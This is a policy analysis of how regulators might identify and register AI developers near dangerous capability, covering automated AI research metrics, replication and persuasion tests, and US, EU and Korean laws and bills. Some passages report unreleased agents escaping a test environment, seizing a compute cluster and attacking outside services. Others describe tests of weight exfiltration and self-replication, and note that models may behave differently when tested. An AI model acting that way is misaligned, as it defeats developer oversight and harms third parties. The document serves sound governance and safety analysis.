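METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting part of it for graphics chips, took them about eight hours. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was around three hours.

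METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it did not consider its June figures robust either. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 could therefore get much the same result. Sixteen hours is two working days of programming, whereas technological autonomy means outdoing the world's scientists and engineers combined, including their work in laboratories and factories.

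Anthropic directly measures how much of its own research work AI does. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. One set of Claude models studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. The ratings run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

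Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It did no measured part of the work fully autonomously. Leading 26% of the work doesn't mean Claude is 26% of the way to an automated laboratory, because automating the last tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first ones. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, people would need 74% of the time they needed before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90%, it would go ten times as fast.

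OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene.

Few outsiders have tested whether AI can do research that experts would accept. In one such test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with models being better at carrying out research than at judging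 what is worth finding or when a result is sound.

The most thorough outside study of a single company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi gives the plausible range for this speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's main caveat, that the speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

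According to Globaia, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. On a simple reading, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just under the doubling that the company's threshold requires. A slightly higher estimate would put it over the threshold. The summary adds that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

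The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests had found no recent speedup as of August 2026. Unreleased models may explain some of the disagreement. According to thezvi, including Anthropic's newest internal models raises one estimate of the speedup from 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator that tested only the models a company sells would underestimate the company's capabilities.

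### Replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the component skills of replication separately in simulated environments. Its *RepliBench* (2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's parameters out of a protected system, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, but on only nine when the institute used the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

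Later models do better on the institute's replication tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best success rate at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Taking over computers is one of the skills that replication requires, and a real attack is better evidence of that skill than a simulated one.

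These tests don't measure whether copies could spread faster than people could remove them, which would make a replicating system prepotent. Suppose every two copies produce one more each day. If defenders then find and delete 60% of all copies daily, the population shrinks by 40% a day and soon disappears. If they find only 20%, it grows by 20% a day and is more than 200 times larger after a month. Tests of component skills help estimate the rate of copying, but the rate of removal depends on cloud companies, police and network operators, and nobody has tested how well they would respond to such a system.

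### Persuasion

The most impressive headline result is for social acumen. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because participants gave up real money.

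The comparison may understate what such a system could do, since a canvasser can hold only one conversation at a time and an AI system can hold millions. But a donation is small and voluntary, and it does not commit the donor to giving again. A prepotent system would have to persuade governments to surrender control of vital resources while rival politicians, journalists and foreign states argued against it, perhaps using AI themselves. Success with individual donors is weak evidence that a system could overcome organised opposition.

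### Automated research as a trigger

Persuasion and replication tests have a more basic weakness as criteria for identifying groups. They measure a model, which thousands of customers may rent, so a high score would apply equally to its developer and to a shop that uses it to answer emails.

The extent to which AI does a group's own research is a better trigger, because it bears on the group's capacity to build its next system, which is what Critch and Krueger's Direction 26 is meant to identify. It is relevant to every route to prepotence, since a group could put capable automated researchers to work on replication, persuasion or anything else. It can also reveal progress that a compute threshold would miss. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. A regulator watching only the size of training runs would have missed the doubling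 of the company's pace.

A sensible trigger would combine the share of research that AI leads with the amount of computing behind it, because the share alone doesn't show how close a group is to prepotent AI. A student who lets a chatbot do an entire machine-learning project has automated all of his research but is no closer to building a prepotent system. Anthropic's 26% is significant because about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

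The hardest question is how much automation makes research dangerous, because nobody agrees on how much gains in staff productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through staff productivity would take about ten times the fourfold gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the gain was really fourfold. It also argues that overall progress would probably double if people worked even five times faster, rather than the roughly 40 times that Anthropic's reasoning implies. A company whose staff work four times faster would therefore be close to the threshold of doubled progress by Redwood's estimate, but far from it by Anthropic's.

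Specialists doubt that a precise boundary is possible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers by Krueger and two colleagues. Fourteen of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many were sceptical about red lines. One complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract danger that motivates it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that new data may not settle the matter, because people who expect progress to accelerate and people who expect it to level off interpret the same evidence using different assumptions.

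These objections are strong against a red line that would halt research, but weaker against a reporting duty, which, like registration, can work with a rough threshold.

### Proposals to make developers report it

IFP published 23 policy measures on automated AI research in August 2026. Under the first, developers would disclose how AI is changing their research. They would publish figures on the size of their research staff, the tasks they delegate to AI, how often people step in, how they divide their computing, and how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones. IFP wants this disclosure to be voluntary, and would limit legal mandates to matters such as risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

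Voluntary disclosure would be more useful for public debate than for capacity oversight, because an authority has to compare every group on the same terms and a developer with alarming figures has the most reason to withhold them. IFP does want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to draw up thresholds for unacceptable risk in advance. It argues that people who disagree about whether progress will accelerate could still agree on what to do if it did. Critch and Krueger made a similar conditional argument for oversight in general.

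Some proposals go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports about internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially speed up or automate AI development. Read literally, this could exclude the ordinary case where a researcher asks a model to do the work. A plan from November 2026 would add duties on AI-built AI to a federal bill. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he would also let regulators block training or internal use where the risk was unacceptable.

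Any such duty needs standard measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 and single out four that governments could collect confidentially:

- how much developers rely on AI in major decisions, such as which models to train;
- how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour;
- how a developer divides its computing among different activities;
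- what share of research spending goes on computing rather than people.

The last of these is the easiest to calculate. If a developer's annual computing bill rose from $600 million to $1.8 billion while its staff costs stayed at $400 million, computing's share of the two costs would rise from 60% to 82%. AI could have taken over more of the research, or the company could have bought more chips for larger experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measurement is reliable and recommend reading several together. A rising computing share would be stronger evidence of automation if staff also reported that AI was choosing the experiments.

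Anthropic has offered three of its own measurements as a possible standard. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company thinks other developers could reproduce them with outside validation. The measurements cover the automation of research, the supervision of AI agents, and the division of computing between safety work and other research. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of any such measurement would make it limit its research.

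They suggest a different threshold, based on human understanding. Auditors would pick a piece of research and require the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not, work on it would stop until they could. This would detect when a group had started to build things that nobody there understood, but it would not measure how close the group was to a prepotent system.

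### Where the measurements are weak

Developers produce most of these figures themselves, often with their own models. If Claude's estimates of its own contribution tend to be too high or too low, the error affects every edition of Anthropic's index. A company that used a different model as judge might get a different result for identical work. Staff surveys have a similar problem. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

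Outside review has caught some of these weaknesses. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, poorly designed staff survey. In November, METR judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers could not fully check that judgement because Anthropic had removed many details from what METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that explaining the speedup would help other developers go faster.

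Timing is a problem even when the measurements are accurate, since a test can detect an ability only once some model has it. Regulators can allow for this by setting a warning level below the level they fear. If an ability doubles every *T* months and developers test every *t* months, it can grow by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T*)

between tests. With a doubling time of four months and a test every six, the factor is about 2.8, so the warning level for time horizons should be no more than about a third of the dangerous one. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the factor would be 8. A margin that was ample when lawmakers chose it could thus become useless during the acceleration it was meant to detect. More frequent tests would help, as would judgements like Anthropic's in November that take expected models into account.

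Results also depend on the model's tools and how much computing power testers use. A model that succeeds at a task in 7% of attempts will usually look incapable if it gets one try, but it has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A wealthy group could afford thousands of attempts, so an authority that tests on a small budget will underestimate what the group can do. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A test can no longer rule out more advanced abilities once models pass nearly all its tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

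### Resources first, tests second

A scheme could use both resource measures and tests. A group's computing power and research spending would determine whether it has to register and be tested. The test results, together with reports on automated research, would determine how strict its further duties are. Heim and Koessler proposed a similar order for individual models, with training compute as the first filter.

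Suppose that 60 groups exceed the resource threshold and five of them are close to being able to build a prepotent system. If the tests identify four of the five and wrongly flag 10% of the other 55, about ten groups face full audits instead of 60. Because one of the five would escape the audits, a group with a reassuring test result should always stay on the register, report its resources and take the next round of tests.

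The rule for doubtful results matters as much as the tests. If regulators needed proof of a dangerous ability before imposing stricter duties, developers would benefit from weak tests. Regulators could instead presume that the stricter duties apply to any large group whose tests are saturated, out of date or closed to outside testers, until the group shows otherwise. The developer, which has the models, data and staff, would then have to produce good evidence. This would be unfair to small groups, but the resource threshold would already have excluded most of them.

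A well-funded laboratory with no finished model, such as SSI in July 2026, would have nothing to test. It would register because of its resources, report how much of its research AI was doing, and start testing with its first capable internal model. The design would still miss a small group that stole or downloaded a powerful model, unless the authority found the group by other means.

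## Whom do present laws and bills cover, and what must they register?

No law in force mentions prepotent AI, but several already use a developer's resources to decide what it must do. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all start from the compute that went into a model, and the American states also consider the size of the company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, finds that they largely agree that a developer must write a safety framework (a plan for finding and limiting severe risks), publish at least part of it, assess its models and reduce the dangers it finds. The nine agree much less on which developers have these duties, which is the question that capacity oversight criteria address.

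### Five laws

| Law | Trigger | What the developer registers or files | Outside audit | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or one that the European Commission designates | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will | The Act does not require one | The Commission publishes a list of models; trade secrets stay confidential |
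| California, SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need over $500 million in yearly revenue | No register; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used one | Framework public, with redactions; risk summaries and incident reports confidential |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, after amendment | Registration from November 2026, other duties from January 2027; serious incidents within 72 hours | Optional, as in California | Framework public, with redactions |
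| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, in a law similar to California's and New York's | A safety framework | Every year from 2028 | Framework public, with redactions |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | A system trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that meets further conditions | Results of its risk management, to the science ministry | The Act does not require one | Results go to the ministry |

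Europe has the lowest compute threshold and applies it most flexibly. A developer that notifies the Commission may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's parameters, data, compute, test results and number of users. A model is presumed to have wide reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union use it.

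Annex XIII is closer to Critch and Krueger's idea than a single number is, because it combines quantities with judgements about ability. The Commission could use it to designate a small model that had learned from a much stronger one. But every criterion in the annex describes a model or its users, so the Commission could not designate a company merely because it had a million chips and a large research staff.

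The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settle some disputes over how to count compute. The total includes compute spent on making synthetic data, and the Commission expects a developer to estimate it before the main training run starts. A group that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A group that fine-tuned the model with 1% of its original compute would have no duties as its developer, however much the change added to the model's abilities.

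The California Department of Technology lists the state's definitions on its website and must review them every year. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The definition therefore covers a developer from the start of a training run. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

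New York adopted similar thresholds and added a register run by an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration opened two months before the other duties begin, so the office should have a list of companies before it has to enforce those duties.

Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it. CSIS reports that the requirement was in the first version of New York's bill but met fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added it in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept the requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same two thresholds as California's passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

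South Korea's act has been in force since January 2026. A decree sets the compute threshold and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. Large foreign companies must also name a representative in the country whom the ministry can question.

### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

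- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun to. It must publish a report on each new model it releases and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development during the past 36 months. It must register, publish a safety framework and undergo an audit every year.
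- A very large frontier developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess it continuously.

The large tier's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of the sum in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. However, a developer must also meet the revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue stays in the bottom tier.

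The registration duty would start a year after the act became law, or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large, whichever came later. From then on, the developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had filed a disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and paid a fee. The statement would give the company's names, its addresses and three contacts. A private company would also have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, and sooner if a model changed owners or the details in the statement changed.

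The Under Secretary would publish the list of registered developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers and notes that the Commerce Department, at least, would know who owns each one. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds to reject a complete statement, so developers would have to register but would not need a licence.

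A developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1% of what the smallest developer that counts as large spends on AI, so a company in a hurry might pay it rather than register. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which is a stronger sanction.

The register would identify a company's owners, but not how many chips it had, what models it was training or how much of its research was done by AI. The government would get some of this information from other filings. Every three months, large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

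The annual audit would check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents. For very large developers, the licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, and would report at least every six months. Developers would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the annual audit. The verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

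The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

### The reworked bill and its rivals

LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill went to House committees on 23 July. In November, Trahan began to rework it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The July text would instead bar states from adding any new duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the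 changes.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later. It is therefore unclear who would have to disclose automated research. If the duty applied only to developers in the large tier and above, a laboratory without revenue could automate all its research without having to disclose it.

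Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no consensus in Congress on which core ideas a final law could include, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, traces the draft to a framework that the company published in June. The framework applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue is over $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research is over $1 billion. A developer that spends that much on research is therefore covered even if it sells nothing.

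Under Anthropic's draft bill, covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to register with the department and review each developer regularly. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that only a federal judge could halt a model, at the department's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Its powers to intervene do look weaker, since the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act without first going to court. But Anthropic's either-or test is a better criterion for finding capable groups.

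The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and are offered to others by their developers.

The other is a plan by Representative Pramila Jayapal to charter AI companies much as the government charters national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need approval from a new authority. The plan would cover a group before it trained anything. But it does not define "AI company", so it could also cover thousands of businesses that could never build a frontier model. Because the charter is a licence,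 it also needs much better evidence than a register does.

### What a useful register would contain

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest design for a register. It notes that governments already keep registers of drugs, pesticides, chemicals and nuclear materials, and it gives four purposes for one of AI models. A register would help officials monitor what the leading models can do, identify which models a rule applies to, write better rules, and build expertise inside government.

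They would register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data;
- at least 10¹² parameters in use at a time;
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the model learned mainly from data about a high-risk field or had shown dangerous ability in one. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication and self-improvement.

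Several conditions together catch models that a compute threshold alone would miss. By the usual formula, training a model with 10¹² parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below 10²⁶, but the developer would still have to register the model because of its size. The last condition is the most relevant to prepotence, because a system built to copy itself might need far less compute than a general-purpose model. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as having shown the ability.

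Each entry would identify the developer and describe the model's size, architecture, training compute, data, hardware, security and intended uses. It would also include the results of any tests the developer had run. McKernon and colleagues would not require particular tests, because they thought existing ones were too immature. Developers would mostly report information they already had, and would confirm or update their entries twice a year.

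Developers could avoid filing a new form for every small update by grouping related models into a family and describing only the most capable ones. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by, for example, 20% in size, compute or data. If officials compare each version only with the one before, a developer could double a model's compute through four successive increases of 19% (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without filing a full entry. Measuring growth from the last full entry would close this loophole.

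The main penalty for failing to register a model would be losing customers. Businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was on the register, and would face fines if it was not. McKernon and colleagues compare this duty to the rule that American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. To make checking possible, the register would have a public, searchable list with an identifier for each model, while most of the technical details stayed confidential. Developers that failed to register would also pay fines, preferably set as a percentage of turnover.

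Barring unregistered models should work well against a company that sells to phone makers and search engines. It has no effect on a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself, because there are no customers to lose. A similar rule for suppliers could bar cloud companies from renting out enough chips for a frontier training run until the customer shows that it has registered.

The proposal would also have developers register a model before public release rather than before training. McKernon and colleagues chose this stage because information is more reliable by then and many experimental models never leave the laboratory. They accept that a model could cause harm earlier, for instance by escaping during tests, and think governments should eventually see models during development. Registration at release could be too late to be useful for prepotent AI.

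Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who co-wrote the paper, has argued for a national registry of large models since 2023. She has also proposed that governments license private bodies to oversee developers, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble these bodies. She later worked with Bodkin on comprehension audits, in which staff must explain their research without help from AI. A register could record the results of these audits, which would reveal more than a model's size.

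A register for capacity oversight would need the FRONTIER Act's information about companies, this information about models, and further information that neither set includes. The most important additions are the total computing power a group can use (including rented chips), its spending on AI research, its planned training runs, the abilities of its best internal model, and the share of its research that AI does. A group would file all of this even if it had released nothing.

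### One company's year

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. A companion story, *The Frontier Scenario*, follows an invented company called Unicorn AI and is meant to show what such a system would be like from the inside.

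Unicorn has just raised a large sum and plans a training run of about four times the threshold. Its engineers and lawyers check the plan and the accounts against the statute and determine for themselves that the law now covers the company. Within 60 days, Unicorn files a safety framework for five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. For each area, it states how it tests its models, which results will make it add precautions, and which will make it notify the government. It also names an officer responsible for the framework. Once the regulator approves the framework, it goes into a public catalogue, so Unicorn can no longer change its commitments without the public being able to see.

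A few weeks later, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners moves in permanently, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do at the largest banks. They see the company's test results and records of internal decisions, but do not approve its research. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally, and a separate federal team has 30 days to test the model without its usual safeguards. In the story, this team finds that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn had thought and crosses a threshold in Unicorn's own framework. Unicorn has seven days to submit a plan, and it cannot use the model until the problem is fixed.

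Every quarter, Unicorn also reports confidentially how much of its research is done by AI, including the share of computing used for autonomous work and the share of results that a person checks. The examiners make their own estimates, so a large difference between their figures and Unicorn's would reveal a mistake or a lie. When a new system of agents takes over much of Unicorn's testing, the company has four business days to report the change. The public sees only combined totals for all developers.

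These quarterly reports are the scheme's most valuable part for overseeing capacity, because they track a company's ability to build its next system. They also come with a check that most self-reported figures lack.

The story makes the start of the process look easier than it would be. Unicorn is far above the threshold, so nobody has to argue about how to count its computation. At Heim and Koessler's prices, its run would cost about $280 million in computing alone, so it would also meet the spending test. A company planning 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP plus a lot of synthetic data would have a choice about whether to file. The story also treats Unicorn as covered while its run is only planned, but the blueprint covers a company only once it has started training. Neither document requires evaluation during training, so the government first tests the model after it exists. The resident examiners might notice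 a problem sooner if the company already had a team of them before the run began.

### Capacity or a training run?

A hypothetical laboratory shows how much the choice of trigger matters. For each of the past three years, it has spent $1.2 billion on AI research, $400 million of it on training. It has no revenue, and it has just begun a training run that will use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

California would count this laboratory as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework or summaries of internal risk. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the bottom tier, which requires neither registration nor an audit. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it. Anthropic's framework and the blueprint both would. Europe would cover the laboratory only if it intended to put the model on the European market. The case is plausible because the laboratory resembles SSI, the start-up with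 no product.

If the laboratory had not yet begun its run, only Jayapal's charter plan would clearly cover it. Europe's rules can apply slightly before a run starts, once a developer knows it will cross the threshold. All the others apply only once the run begins. They therefore cover groups that are already using their capacity for such a run, but not those that use their computing for smaller experiments or steal a finished model.

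The wording can leave doubt about whether a developer is covered while a training run is in progress. Suppose a developer has done 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a planned 3 × 10²⁶. California's law covers the developer because it counts the computing power a developer intends to use. The FRONTIER Act refers to an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer could argue that no such model exists yet. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and copying California's phrase about intentions would fix the problem.

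The laws and bills also differ in the harms they cover. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. CSIS finds similar definitions in all the current American state bills. A system might never cause such an incident if it became unstoppable because society gradually came to depend on it, or if it persuaded governments to hand over control peacefully. Europe's broader list of risks includes large-scale manipulation, as does the blueprint's.

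Europe's AI Act covers internal models poorly. It mainly applies to models that a company puts on the market, and it excludes research and development before that. A recital also leaves out models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covers a model used only to design the company's next model. American drafting covers internal models better. California collects summaries of the risks from internal use, and the FRONTIER Act extends both the quarterly reports and the verifiers' work to internal models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, praises the bill for giving insight into laboratories as entities and into what they deploy internally.

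The AI Kill Switch Act does worse and might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

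Present laws and bills mostly do not cover state projects. The European and South Korean acts exclude AI for defence and national security. The FRONTIER Act does not exempt government laboratories by name, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a tax-funded laboratory would probably not meet the revenue test. Legislators have reasons to keep military secrets off a commercial register. They could still require government laboratories to register with an office cleared to handle secrets, because an unstoppable system would be just as dangerous if an army owned it.

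These laws cover foreign developers that do business in the country. The FRONTIER Act covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce", while Europe and South Korea require many foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The laws do not cover a developer that works abroad and sells nothing in the country. That developer's own government may keep a register, but perhaps for another purpose. McKernon and colleagues describe a Chinese government register, announced in 2021, of algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion. Its main aim is to prevent social disruption, so it would not necessarily show which Chinese groups had the most computing power.

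### Costs, definitions and newcomers

The most common objection to reporting is that it takes time and money away from research. McKernon and colleagues warn that excessive demands could slow innovation and overwhelm the officials who have to read the forms, so they propose collecting only what serves a stated purpose. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it affects few companies, which Representative Scott Franklin describes as a handful in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both answers are convincing for registration. If the federal office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000, or about 0.15% of the smallest one's average spending on AI.

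Audits are more expensive than registration, and the people to do them may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework depends on evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that don't exist and will take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act allows for this in part, since a very large developer would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with room for clients. The simpler annual audit has no such condition, so it could fall due before enough competent auditors were available. Governments can begin with registration, which needs no new science.

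Conflicting definitions are a nuisance for developers. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above Europe's threshold but below every other threshold in the table. California's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not synthetic data, which Europe counts. Revenue tests also differ, so a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as large in California but not under the FRONTIER Act.

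A single federal law would remove some of these differences, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would do so by blocking the states' own rules. The developer in this example would then lose its duty to publish a framework, and no other duty would replace it. Trahan's plan avoids that by keeping stricter state laws, but it leaves more than one set of rules. To reduce that burden, McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments recognise each other's registrations, so that one filing can serve in several places. Governments could keep different thresholds as long as they agreed on how to record the same facts.

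The last objection is that regulation protects large companies from new rivals, because a fixed cost is a bigger burden for a smaller firm. The FRONTIER Act lends this some support, because it would give today's leading companies a year to register, write a framework and hire an auditor, but give a company that became large later only 90 days. However, thresholds in the hundreds of millions of dollars exclude most start-ups, and a company on its way to spending $1 billion can anticipate the duty. Giving newcomers a year for the audit, while still requiring them to register within 90 days, would answer most of the objection and still let the authority know who they are.

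## What can an outside auditor see, and how are trade secrets kept?

Registration gives an authority only a developer's own account of its computers, models and plans. To check that account, an auditor needs evidence such as model parameters, training methods and reports of security weaknesses. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal this information, so an audit scheme must specify how much auditors may see and how they will protect it.

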